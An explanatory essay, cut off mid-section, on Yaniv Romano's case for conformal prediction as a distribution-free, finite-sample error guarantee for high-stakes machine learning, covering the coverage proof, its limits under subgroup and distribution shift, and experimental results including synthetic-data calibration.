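# Yaniv Romano's case for distribution-free reliability guarantees in high-stakes machine learning

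## The argument and the guarantee behind it

Yaniv Romano is an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering and of computer science at the Technion in Haifa, Israel. He was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford from 2018 to 2020, working with the statistician Emmanuel Candès on measuring the uncertainty of machine-learning predictions. He argues that when errors can have serious consequences, a predictive model should come with a statistical bound on its error, and that the bound should hold with limited data, for any model and any source of data.

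Most predictive models return a single answer. A model trained on the records of past patients takes a new patient's data and returns "normal", and the physician has no direct way to tell how far to trust it. Researchers treat such a model as a black box when they use only its inputs and outputs and assume nothing about how it works inside. Conformal prediction, the technique at the centre of Romano's case, replaces the single answer with a prediction set, such as "normal or concussion", or with a prediction interval if the answer is a number. The size of the set depends on the model's errors on examples kept out of its training. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their co-workers developed the technique from the late 1990s on, and Romano's papers extend it.

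### The argument as Romano states it

Romano made an early statement of the argument in a lecture he gave at eleven universities and institutes between December 2019 and March 2020 (Romano, *Curriculum Vitae*, 2025). His abstract for the Technion, *Reliability, Equity, and Reproducibility in Modern Machine Learning* (Romano, 2020), starts from the fact that algorithms already influence hiring, criminal sentencing, medical diagnosis and scientific discovery. These algorithms are very complex, often brittle, and hard to analyse or interpret, which gives people reason to doubt their reliability and fairness. Romano proposed wrapping statistical tools around any algorithm, rather than replacing it with a simpler one, so that its users keep its accuracy and gain a valid statement of its uncertainty.

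Five years later, Romano (2025) centered the talk *Statistics-Powered Safe ML* on whether a user should trust a model that returns "normal" for a patient who may be healthy or have a concussion or cancer. Romano gave three reasons for doubt: people cannot easily interpret the model, it may behave unpredictably once in use, and its training data may contain wrong, missing or synthetic labels. Romano proposed a design with two layers. A prediction layer of ordinary machine learning produces the answer, and a protection layer of statistical tests comes between that answer and the outcome. Romano required the protection layer to work with any black-box model, with the actual number of examples available (finite-sample), and for any probability distribution that produced the data (distribution-free).

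The European Research Council, the European Union's funder of basic research, supports this programme under the name SafetyBounds, with €1.5 million for 2024 to 2029. In the project abstract, which appears in *Solving the black box effect problem for machine learning* on CORDIS, the EU's database of funded research, Romano calls for "protective ecosystems" that people could plug into any model to monitor it and guarantee its safety.

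The talks don't fully support the step from saying that models are opaque and sometimes fail to saying that a statistical layer is the right remedy. One could also build models that people can inspect, or test models harder before release. The technical papers supply part of the missing support by explaining why other ways of stating uncertainty fall short. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025), a review Romano wrote with Osvaldo Simeone, an engineer at Northeastern University London, discusses Bayesian learning, which expresses uncertainty as a probability distribution over the model's parameters. That distribution is trustworthy only if the analyst's starting assumptions match the process that generated the data, and analysts often choose those assumptions for mathematical convenience. Another method, quantile regression, directly estimates percentiles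 of the answer, such as the 5th and 95th. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) points out that the guarantees for quantile regression cover only specific models, and only in the limit of ever more data. A hospital with a neural network and a few hundred labelled cases can rely on neither method. This is a good reason to prefer conformal prediction to its statistical rivals, but it doesn't settle whether a model that people can inspect would serve better still.

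### What changed between 2020 and 2025

The 2020 lecture had three themes. Reliability meant prediction intervals with a guarantee, and equity meant using the same methods to treat individuals fairly. Reproducibility was the separate problem of finding the few features likely to explain a phenomenon, such as the mutations truly linked to changes in drug resistance, without knowing the distribution of the data. An older version of Romano's homepage has the same three themes, with reproducibility first.

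By May 2025 he had organised the work around three difficulties with data. Labelled examples are scarce, held-out examples may be of low quality, and conditions drift after a model is deployed, when up-to-date labels are lacking. He now treated equity, the aim of guarantees that hold regardless of age, race or ethnicity, as part of the scarcity problem, and reproducibility was no longer a main theme. In a seminar that November, *Statistics-Powered ML*, he presented a way to supplement a small real sample with synthetic data from generative models while controlling the error, however bad the synthetic data are. His applications included protein structure prediction and comparing the win rates of large reasoning models. He also described a drift monitor that works like a running bet against the hypothesis that new data resemble the old, and a method that uses the monitor to correct a model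 as conditions change.

Romano's central argument stayed the same. Its weak point is the standard theory's assumption that future cases resemble the held-out ones, and by 2025 much of the research programme dealt with the ways this assumption fails. His language also became more ambitious, from promising "valid inferential results" in the 2020 abstract to promising safety in the grant and the 2025 talk.

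Medical and scientific examples recur throughout. The 2019 paper opens with the efficacy of a drug (and the risk of a credit default), the 2020 lecture mentions diagnostics and drug resistance, and the 2025 talks use the patient and the proteins. Legal examples are much rarer. Criminal sentencing is one item in the 2020 list, and *With Malice Towards None* (Romano, Barber and colleagues, 2020) mentions bail and parole and describes COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts may use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The paper's running example, though, is college admission. Legal decisions motivate the work, but the grant abstract and the 2025 talks contain no legal examples.

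### How strong the claim is

In the grant abstract, Romano calls the lack of practical guarantees "a significant obstacle" to deploying machine learning in applications that affect people's lives. He does not say that nobody should deploy a model without one. Taken literally, his statement fits poorly with his 2020 premise that such models already help decide who gets a job and how long a criminal sentence lasts. It makes more sense as a judgement that people are using these models on weaker grounds than they should.

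Romano has gone further in work with co-authors. In the paper on equity, he and his colleagues hold that predictions should "always" come with measures of uncertainty that users can easily understand. Simeone and Romano call uncertainty quantification "an essential step" towards reliable deployment in robotics, telecommunications and healthcare, and "a required step" whenever training data are scarce. This comes closest to a precondition, but it states only what reliable use requires and does not restrict who may use a model. Their review also counts Bayesian methods as uncertainty quantification, and these carry no finite-sample guarantee, so the required step need not be distribution-free. Romano also set no precondition for using a model when The Jerusalem Post interviewed him in July 2026 about verifying the results of AI.

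Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) use similar language in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, writing that high-risk settings such as medical diagnostics "demand uncertainty quantification". Both have written papers with Romano, so the agreement is not independent. The evidence has to support the claim that a model in a high-stakes setting should have an error bound that relies on few assumptions, and that such a bound is achievable.

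### Split conformal prediction

The bound is a lower limit on coverage, the probability that the prediction set contains the true answer. The user picks a tolerated miss rate, α, and asks for coverage of at least 1 − α, or 90% when α = 0.1. The data need only be exchangeable, which means that reordering the calibration and test examples would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable.

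The original form of conformal prediction requires, in principle, refitting the model for every candidate answer, and a numerical answer has infinitely many candidates. The split version avoids this by holding some data out of training, and it has four steps.

1. Divide the labelled examples at random into a training set and a calibration set, and fit the model on the training set alone. Let n be the number of calibration examples.
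2. Give each calibration example a conformity score s(x, y), a number that measures how badly the model's prediction for the input x fits the true answer y. Larger is worse. (Simeone and Romano use the name "non-conformity score".)
3. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This score is the threshold q.
4. For a new input x, put into the prediction set every answer y for which s(x, y) ≤ q.

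The user can choose the score. For a numerical answer, the simplest score is the absolute error, which makes the set an interval from the prediction minus q to the prediction plus q. This interval has the same width for everyone, a drawback that conformalized quantile regression removes by using a different score. For a diagnosis, the score can be one minus the probability the model gave to that diagnosis. If q is 0.85, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. For a patient to whom the model gives 0.70 for normal, 0.20 for concussion and 0.06 for cancer, the model alone would return only "normal", but the set also includes concussion.

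The calibration examples must stay out of training because training reduces the model's errors on the examples it uses. A large neural network can bring those errors close to zero and still make large errors on new cases. Errors on examples left out of training are not biased downward in this way.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose the model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital, and the 90th smallest of its 99 calibration errors is 2.5 days. A new patient with a predicted stay of 6 days gets the interval from 3.5 to 8.5 days. If no two scores are equal, the theorem places the coverage of such intervals between 90% and 91%.

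### Why the coverage holds

The proof is an argument about ranks. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores, and let Sₙ₊₁ be the score the new case would get with its true answer. By step 4, the set contains the true answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q. The model is fixed before any of these n + 1 cases comes in, so the same function scores every case, and exchangeable cases give exchangeable scores.

If no two scores are equal, all n + 1 of them can be sorted from smallest to largest. Every ordering of the cases is equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions. If it takes one of the first k, at most k − 1 calibration scores are below it, so it is less than q, the k-th smallest calibration score. Otherwise, at least k calibration scores are below it, so it is greater than q. The set therefore contains the true answer with probability exactly k/(n + 1).

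Rounding up adds less than one, so k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α) and less than (n + 1)(1 − α) + 1. Dividing by n + 1 gives both bounds:

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

In the example, k/(n + 1) is 90/100, so the coverage is exactly 90%, the bottom of the permitted range. With 100 calibration examples, the threshold would be the 91st smallest score and the coverage would be 91/101, or about 90.1%.

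The lower bound holds even when scores are tied. At least k of the n + 1 scores are always no larger than the k-th smallest, and by exchangeability each score is equally likely to be among them, so the probability that any given score is among them is at least k/(n + 1). Ties can break the upper bound, however. If all the scores were equal, every set would contain the true answer and coverage would be 100%. Romano and colleagues saw a milder form of this on two datasets of Facebook comment counts, where ties made some of their intervals wider than the target required.

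The n + 1 in the formula matters when the calibration set is small. With 10 examples, using the 9th smallest score as the 90% point would give coverage of 9/11, or 82%. The formula uses the 10th, which gives 10/11, or 91%. When n is less than 1/α − 1, k exceeds n, so there is no kth smallest score and only the set of all possible answers keeps the guarantee. Avoiding this requires at least 9 examples for 90% coverage and 19 for 95%.

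This short proof meets all three of Romano's requirements. It counts positions among n + 1 scores without letting n grow, so the guarantee is valid in finite samples. It uses only the order of the scores, so the guarantee is distribution-free. The model enters only through a fixed scoring function, so its inner workings are irrelevant. Romano and colleagues prove the result with the training set held fixed, so it applies to the particular model a user has fitted, not just on average over models the user might have fitted.

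### What a poor model does to the sets

The proof does not require the model to be accurate. A poor model makes large errors on the calibration set, which raise the threshold and let more answers into every set. If the 90th smallest error in the hospital example were 9 days instead of 2.5, the patient with a predicted stay of 6 days would get an interval from 0 to 15 days, after removing the impossible negative values. The interval would still be valid at 90%, but it would be of little use for planning beds.

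In the extreme case, a model assigns its probabilities to ten possible diagnoses at random. The set includes the true diagnosis 90% of the time, as the theorem requires, but it also includes each wrong diagnosis equally often, because the random probabilities don't distinguish them. The average set therefore contains nine of the ten diagnoses. A set this large is like a long interval, which Romano and colleagues say means that the model "can say little".

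The "error bounds on predictions" limit how often the prediction sets miss the true answer, not how often the model's own best guess is wrong. The user chooses α, and the model affects only the size of the sets, so a model that misdiagnoses four patients in ten can have the same 90% guarantee as one that misdiagnoses one in fifty. The user can see the model's weakness in the larger sets it produces, at least on average over cases.

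Coverage leads to safety only when combined with a rule for acting on the prediction set, which the theorem does not supply. Simeone and Romano describe control systems that choose only actions that are safe for every answer in the set; such a system meets its safety constraints with probability at least 1 − α. A hospital could likewise discharge a patient only if every diagnosis in the set permits it, so the patient with the set "normal or concussion" would stay. A wrongful discharge could then happen only when the true diagnosis lay outside the set. The probability of that is at most 10% over all patients, provided that new patients resemble the calibration patients; Romano's 2025 slides state both qualifications. Ten per cent may be far too much for a hospital. It can set α to 0.01, and with 99 calibration patients the threshold becomes the largest of their scores. With fewer, the set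 would have to contain every diagnosis, so the rule would allow no discharges.

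## What the guarantee does not promise

On a slide from May 2025, Romano lists two limitations of the standard guarantee. The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are independent draws from one distribution, and it holds only "marginally", meaning on average over the population that the calibration data represent. The second limitation applies even when the assumption is true.

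### Coverage on average and coverage for one patient

Suppose a hospital's prediction sets contain the true diagnosis for 97% of patients in a group that makes up nine-tenths of its admissions, and for 27% of the remaining tenth. The marginal coverage is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 27% = 90%. This meets the hospital's 90% target, even though almost three in four sets in the smaller group omit the true diagnosis.

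Conditional coverage requires the set to contain the true answer with probability at least 1 − α for patients with any given features x. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain how this differs from marginal coverage using a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. With 95% marginal coverage, the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 as long as they are right often enough for older patients, which conditional coverage would rule out.

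This happens because split conformal prediction applies one threshold to everyone. Groups with larger errors exceed it more often, and groups with smaller errors exceed it less often, so overall coverage still meets the target. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, where a model has memorized 90% of a population and learned nothing about the rest. Its prediction sets can reach 90% coverage by including the correct label for everyone it memorized and for no one else.

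Milder versions occur in medical data. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that prediction sets for skin-lesion images met the overall coverage target but covered ordinary moles too often and melanomas too rarely. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) finds the same pattern in predictions of Alzheimer's progression, where high coverage of the easily predicted majority hid low coverage of high-risk patients.

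### Why no method can cover every patient

Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that exact conditional coverage is unattainable without assumptions about the data. When the predicted quantity can be any real number, a method that guarantees conditional coverage of at least 1 − α for every distribution must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every x, except values that have positive probability. The values of a single yes-or-no feature recur, but an exact combination of precise measurements such as weight and blood pressure almost never does.

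Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) give a short proof in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*. They consider a patient whose exact features, x₀, no earlier patient has had, and compare our world with one that is identical except that every possible outcome is equally likely at x₀. Data from the two worlds look the same because neither data set contains anyone with features x₀, so the method must treat the new patient the same way in both. To meet its guarantee in the second world, the method must produce a set that contains, on average, at least a share 1 − α of all possible outcomes, so it must do the same in ours.

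If a hospital stay can last anywhere from 0 to 100 days and α = 0.1, the average length of the set is at least 90 days. The hospital could do equally well by ignoring its data, returning the full range nine times out of ten and an empty set otherwise. If the outcome has no upper limit, the average length is infinite by the same argument.

The argument no longer holds if we assume some connection between the patient at x₀ and patients who are nearly the same. In textbook linear regression, where the errors are normal with constant variance, the usual prediction interval has exact conditional coverage, as Tibshirani and colleagues point out. Weaker assumptions, such as smoothness, give conditional coverage only as the amount of data approaches infinity. A hospital can therefore have a guarantee for each patient if it accepts the kind of assumptions that Romano's programme was designed to avoid.

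Barber and colleagues also studied a weaker requirement, coverage of at least 1 − α within every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to meet it is to require marginal coverage of 1 − αδ. Even if every miss falls in one subgroup, the miss rate there is at most α. To have 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population, a hospital would need 99.5% coverage overall, which requires at least 199 calibration examples and usually produces very wide intervals. Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method can do substantially better.

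Choosing a different technique doesn't help either. Tibshirani and colleagues give a new proof that any method with marginal coverage for all exchangeable data is a form of conformal prediction. Limiting the subgroups in advance does help. If the collection of subgroups is simple enough for the number of calibration examples, a modified split conformal method gives intervals nearly as short as those one could build around the same model if one knew the true distribution of its errors.

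### Calibrating within groups

Romano and colleagues take this route in their paper on equity. Their method, equalized coverage, groups the calibration examples by a chosen attribute, such as race, and computes a separate threshold for each group. A new person gets their group's threshold. The argument about ranks then applies within each group, so the same coverage bounds hold for each, with n counting only that group's calibration examples. The model can still learn from everyone's data.

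The researchers tested the method on a 2016 American survey of medical expenditure covering 15,656 people, 9,640 non-white and 6,016 white. A neural network predicted each person's use of medical services from 139 features, and the target was 90% coverage. They compared fixed-width intervals with conformalized quantile regression, which gives wider intervals for people who are harder to predict. The results below are averages over 40 random splits of the data, with one model trained on both groups. Interval lengths are on the same logarithmic scale as the outcome.

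| Intervals | Calibration | Coverage, non-white | Coverage, white | Length, non-white | Length, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed width | Pooled | 92.0% | 87.1% | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| Fixed width | By group | 90.4% | 90.2% | 2.74 | 3.15 |
| Quantile regression | Pooled | 90.5% | 89.4% | 2.53 | 3.08 |
| Quantile regression | By group | 90.2% | 90.1% | 2.53 | 3.10 |

With pooled calibration, the fixed-width intervals fell about three percentage points short of the target coverage for white people. Calibrating by group corrected this by making white people's intervals longer and the other group's shorter. Quantile regression came close to equal coverage even with pooled calibration. Much of the improvement therefore came from intervals that adapt to the person, but only group calibration guarantees equal coverage. Romano and colleagues want the remaining difference in length to be visible,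 so that decision makers look for its cause and perhaps collect better data.

This test was easy in that it had only two groups, and the smaller had about 2,400 calibration examples in each split. Suppose a hospital wanted 95% coverage for every combination of two sexes, five age bands and four ethnic groups. Each of the 40 groups would need at least 19 calibration examples, or 760 in total if patients were spread evenly, just to avoid prediction sets that contain every possible answer. Simeone and Romano describe a typical calibration set as having between 10/α and 100/α examples. That would be 200 to 2,000 per group, or 8,000 to 80,000 in all.

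Romano acknowledges this "sample size barrier" in his slides and has since tried to overcome it with synthetic data. In the Alzheimer's study, the repair restored coverage for most high-risk groups but failed for the rarest, which had fewer than 20 calibration examples. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* raises the issue that a hospital with plenty of labelled examples of a rare condition might prefer to use them to train a better model.

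Equalized coverage also protects only groups that someone has chosen and recorded. The method needs a protected attribute, and Romano and colleagues note that the law sometimes forbids decision makers to use one. Other definitions of equal coverage are also reasonable. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) proposes equal coverage across groups for people with the same true outcome, and finds that this is generally incompatible with Romano and colleagues' version.

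### The luck of a single calibration set

The guarantee averages over calibration sets as well as patients. Once a hospital has calibrated its model, the threshold is fixed, and the coverage for future patients depends on who happened to be in the calibration set.

If no scores are equal, this coverage follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution exactly. For each calibration score, the proportion of future scores below it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, so the coverage is the k-th smallest of these n proportions, and the k-th smallest of n uniform numbers has this Beta distribution. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the distribution is Beta(90, 10), which has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1/101), or about 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and about 6% give coverage below 85%.

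Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, argue that this makes the usual promise misleading for hospitals. A hospital normally calibrates a model once and then uses it on many patients, but coverage would average 90% only if the hospital kept recalibrating on fresh data. They trained a model to recognize nine types of tissue in images of the colon and calibrated it on many separate small sets. With 10 images per set, 19% of the sets gave coverage below 85%, close to the 20% that the Beta distribution predicts, but the problem disappeared with 200 images per set.

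The criticism is correct for very small calibration sets, where the theorem still holds but offers little reassurance. The problem shrinks quickly as data accumulate. With 999 examples and α = 0.1, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is under one percentage point. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) gives new proofs that, with high probability, split conformal prediction comes close to its target coverage for the calibration set actually used.

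A hospital can also guard against an unlucky calibration set. If its threshold is the 95th smallest of its 99 scores instead of the 90th, about 97% of calibration sets will give coverage of at least 90%. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call this a two-level guarantee, because it has one probability for the patients and another for the calibration set. Kladny and colleagues consider such guarantees useful only with very large calibration sets. That seems too pessimistic, because even the ordinary threshold with 99 examples gives 94% confidence that coverage is at least 85%.

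### When new patients differ from the old

The other limitation Romano identifies is distribution shift. Suppose the calibration patients come from a distribution P and the new patient from a distribution Q. The total variation distance between them, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

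For any fixed threshold, "the set contains the true answer" is one such event, so its probability under Q is within TV(P, Q) of its probability under P. Averaging over calibration sets gives

coverage under Q ≥ 1 − α − TV(P, Q).

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) states the result in this form. If the distance is 0.15, a 90% guarantee falls to 75%. Coverage would drop this much if, in every 100 patients, 15 whose sets were right were replaced by 15 whose sets were wrong. Many shifts do less harm, and coverage rises if the new patients are easier to predict. Simeone and Romano give a more general bound for calibration examples that each come from a different distribution. It subtracts twice a weighted average of the distances, so if every distance were 0.15, the guarantee would be only about 60%.

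The hospital could compensate by calibrating for higher coverage. With a distance of 0.05, calibrating for 95% leaves 90% after the shift, but with a distance of 0.15 the hospital would have to calibrate for 105% to keep 90%, which is impossible. It also needs to know the distance, or at least an upper limit on it. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating the distance impractical without knowing the probability densities of P and Q, and the corrections that Long and colleagues study rely on a known limit on the size of the shift.

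This is a serious problem for a method valued for needing few assumptions. Other methods tolerate particular kinds of shift, but the user must specify which. *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024), a blog post on medical uses of the technique, warns that there is no "knowledge-free" way around the problem. Romano's work on monitoring drift uses data from after deployment to detect or correct such failures, which cannot be done with the original calibration set alone.

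### What an average is worth for a single decision

Even without distribution shift, a guarantee that holds on average may be the wrong one for a decision about a single patient. Barber and colleagues, who include Romano's longtime collaborator Candès, judge marginal coverage insufficient for practical purposes. A patient who receives an inaccurate prediction is not helped by the accuracy of another patient's.

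Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, consider a doctor who must decide from a photograph of a patient's skin whether to send the patient straight to a specialist. The decision depends on how likely a rare but deadly condition is. A prediction set may include the condition, but it doesn't show whether the probability is 2% or 40%. Acting on the set alone makes sense for someone who wants the best result in the worst case, but not every doctor should decide that way. Hullman, Wu and colleagues also find medical papers that describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty, a description the theorem does not support.

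In *Marginally Useful*, Cotton (2026) identifies a further limitation of fixed-width intervals, which are built as if the model's errors had the same spread for everyone. A full probability forecast made from such intervals falls short of the best possible one, and more calibration data cannot reduce the shortfall. The shortfall is the information that a patient's features still contain about the size and shape of the model's error. Cotton accepts that the coverage guarantee is genuine, and exempts conformalized quantile regression from the result because its intervals vary with the patient. The objection therefore has less force against Romano's own method than against the simplest version of the technique.

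The best reply is that a weaker true statement is more useful than a stronger one that nobody can support. Romano describes the aim as "honestly reporting what can be inferred from data". A reliable probability for each diagnosis would help the doctor more than a set of possible diagnoses. But Hullman and colleagues themselves point out that neural networks' probabilities are often unreliable, and that making them reliable across many groups can take an impractical amount of data. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) develops a method with approximate conditional coverage for simple cases, but keeps marginal calibration as its main approach because it is valid with limited data and without assumptions about the distribution. Jessica Hullman (2024), in *conformal prediction and people*, likewise prefers an incomplete measure of uncertainty to a bare prediction.

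Whether marginal coverage is enough depends on who is deciding. A hospital that sets a discharge policy for thousands of patients cares about the overall error rate, which marginal coverage bounds. But a doctor who reads "90%" as the chance that the prediction set contains a particular patient's true outcome is relying on the kind of strong, unsupported claim the method was supposed to replace.

Average coverage does, however, limit how many patients can have low coverage. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, shows that when marginal coverage is 1 − α, at least 1 − δ of cases have conditional coverage of 1 − α/δ or more, for any share δ. With 95% marginal coverage, at least 90% of patients have coverage of 50% or more. The bound improves if coverage varies little between patients. With a variance of 0.01, typical of Colombo's estimates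 on four datasets, the 50% becomes 65%. Both figures are far below 95%, and the higher one requires an estimate of conditional coverage whose error has a known limit. Neither bound identifies the patients whose coverage falls below it.

Zhou and colleagues try to find the groups that matter by training a second model, on a small labelled sample from the new population, to predict where the first is likely to be wrong. They then calibrate separately for cases of high and low predicted reliability. The second model reduces a patient's many features to a single number, so the groups can stay large. The guarantee applies to the groups this model defines, which are closer to the groups that matter when the model is more accurate.

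For some questions about individuals, even an average guarantee is impossible. In *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects*, Tao, Zhou and Yang (2026) consider the difference a treatment makes to one person. Nobody can observe this difference, because no patient both receives a treatment and goes without it. They prove that any distribution-free set with the desired coverage of such effects has infinite expected length, even under the standard assumptions of causal inference. A doctor can give a range for a patient's blood pressure after taking a drug, valid on average over patients, but has no comparable range for how much the drug changed it.

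## What experiments and field uses show

Coverage can be proved as long as the data are exchangeable. Experiments are needed to find out whether the prediction sets are small enough to be useful, and what happens when the data change.

### Intervals that vary in width

Romano and colleagues introduced conformalized quantile regression in 2019 to make intervals shorter by fitting their width to each patient. The method starts with estimates of the 5th and 95th percentiles of each patient's outcome. A model learns a percentile by minimizing a lopsided penalty called the pinball loss. For the 95th percentile of a hospital stay, each day of underestimation adds 0.95 to the penalty and each day of overestimation adds 0.05. Because the penalty per day is 19 times as large for underestimates, the model raises its estimate until only about 5% of stays exceed it.

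These estimates can be wrong, and the calibration set corrects them. If q_lo(x) and q_hi(x) are the two estimates for a patient with features x, the conformity score is

s(x, y) = max{q_lo(x) − y, y − q_hi(x)}.

The score is the distance from the true answer to the nearest end of the estimated range, counted as negative if the answer falls inside. For a patient with an estimated range of 3 to 9 days, a stay of 11 days scores 2 and a stay of 8 days scores −1. The threshold q comes from the sorted scores in the usual way, and the final interval runs from q_lo(x) − q to q_hi(x) + q. If q is 0.5, this patient's interval is 2.5 to 9.5 days. If the original ranges were too wide, q is negative and both ends move inward. The coverage proof still applies because it works for any score.

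Romano and colleagues first tested conformalized quantile regression on simulated data with uneven spread and a few extreme outliers. They used 2,000 examples to fit and calibrate and 5,000 to test, with a coverage target of 90%. Fixed-width intervals had a length of 2.91 and covered 91.4% of the answers. Conformalized quantile regression reduced the average length to 1.99, with 91.06% coverage. An older adaptive method, which scales each interval by the typical error for similar cases, reduced it only to 2.86. Romano and colleagues note that this method is generally weak because it learns the typical error from training examples, on which a model's errors are misleadingly small.

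They then compared ten methods on eleven public datasets, randomly splitting each dataset 20 times. The table gives averages for the methods that use neural networks or random forests, again with a 90% target. Lengths are in units of the average size of the outcome.

| Method | Length, neural network | Coverage, neural network | Length, random forest | Coverage, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
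| Fixed-width conformal | 2.16 | 89.92% | 2.24 | 89.99% |
| Older adaptive conformal | 1.81 | 89.95% | 1.82 | 89.95% |
| Quantile regression, uncalibrated | 1.49 | 88.51% | 2.23 | 92.62% |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 1.40 | 90.05% | 1.41 | 90.33% |

Random splitting makes the calibration and test examples exchangeable, so the theorem guarantees the coverage of the calibrated methods. The main finding is that conformalized quantile regression gave the shortest intervals, even though it set aside half of its data for calibration while the uncalibrated versions trained on all of it.

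The uncalibrated neural networks fell short of the target coverage by only 1.5 percentage points on average, which is weak evidence that calibration is essential. A better argument for calibration is that users can't tell in advance how far a model will err, or in which direction. The uncalibrated random forests exceeded the target, and their intervals were over 50% longer than the calibrated ones. Romano and colleagues also cite other researchers' experiments, in which the coverage of quantile neural networks ranged from the target of 95% to well below 50%, depending on the training settings.

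A hospital planning its beds might worry mainly about stays that are longer than predicted. The basic method limits only the total miss rate, so all the misses could be of that kind. Romano and colleagues give a variant with a separate threshold for each end of the interval, which limits each kind of miss to 5%. This variant lengthened the neural network's intervals from 1.40 to 1.58.

### Fifteen real examples and a thousand synthetic ones

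All of this requires enough calibration data, which is hard to find for small groups. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Maor Lotan and colleagues, 2025), which Romano co-wrote, supplements the real examples with synthetic ones, such as images from a generative model. Simply mixing the two would break the guarantee, because synthetic examples come from a different distribution.

Their method first computes a threshold from the synthetic scores. For each position in the ranking of the real scores, it then finds a window of synthetic scores where that real score would probably fall if both kinds of data had the same distribution. A "score transporter" maps each candidate answer's score to a nearby synthetic score within the right window, and the answer enters the prediction set if the mapped score is no larger than the synthetic threshold. Bashari and colleagues prove that this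 is equivalent to using the synthetic threshold when it lies between two particular real scores, and otherwise using whichever of the two is nearer, so poor synthetic data can do only limited harm.

The main test used 30 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each class, the researchers had 15 real images and 1,000 from the image generator Stable Diffusion, and they aimed for 95% coverage within every class. Ordinary conformal prediction needs at least 19 real examples for this, so it returned all 30 labels every time. Calibrating on the synthetic images alone gave coverage from 0.6% to 99.3%, depending on the class. The combined method returned between 2.9 and 7.4 labels on average, with coverage between 93.6% and 99.4%, and reached the target in 20 of the 30 classes.

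The theorem that Romano's slides summarize as "Valid coverage (no matter how good GenAI is)" gives a lower bound on coverage for any generator, but the bound can be below the coverage the user asked for. With these sample sizes and a 95% target, the threshold is never below the largest of the 15 real scores. A new real score is no larger than that with probability 15/16, so the guaranteed coverage is 93.75%. With a 90% target, the threshold can drop to the 13th smallest real score, and the guarantee is only 13/16, or 81.25%. This shortfall occurred in practice with Siberian huskies. Stable Diffusion's images of them differ a good deal from real ones, and at the 90% target the method covered huskies only 80.4% of the time, which matches the bound to within sampling error.

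Users can change the settings to raise the bound, but with 15 real examples it is always a multiple of 1/16. The only bound that reaches 95% is therefore 100%, which again requires all 30 labels. Bashari and colleagues recommend leaving the settings alone because the bound describes the worst case. This is reasonable for a user who trusts the generator, but trusting it means making an assumption about the data.

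The comparison with sets of 30 labels also makes the improvement look larger than it is. Anyone willing to accept 93.75% coverage can get it by using the largest score among the 15 real images as the threshold. Ordinary conformal prediction does this when the target is 90%, and in the same experiment it gave sets of 2.7 to 6.8 labels. For huskies, it gave 94.1% coverage with 4.0 labels, while the synthetic method with a 95% target gave the same coverage with 4.2.

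Synthetic images help when they resemble the real ones, as they do for cigarette lighters. For lighters, they raised coverage from 94.2% to 96.8% while adding less than half a label to the average prediction set. They also reduced the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets from about 6 percentage points to about 2. With a 90% coverage target, they reduced the average set for lighters from 5.4 labels to 3.9, with coverage of 89.6%.

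The "synthetic" data can also be real data from another source. In a test on American medical expenditure, Bashari and colleagues combined 15 people per age group from a recent survey panel with 1,000 from the previous one, and coverage came close to the 90% target. A hospital could use last year's patients the same way. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) extends the approach to other kinds of error, such as the false negative rate, and applies it to protein structure prediction.

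### Betting against the claim that nothing has changed

Even with synthetic data, the few real examples must come from the same distribution as the new cases. That distribution can change after deployment without anyone noticing, because labels for new cases arrive late or never. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, describe a monitor that needs no labels. It tracks the entropy of an image classifier's output, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many answers and low when it strongly favors one.

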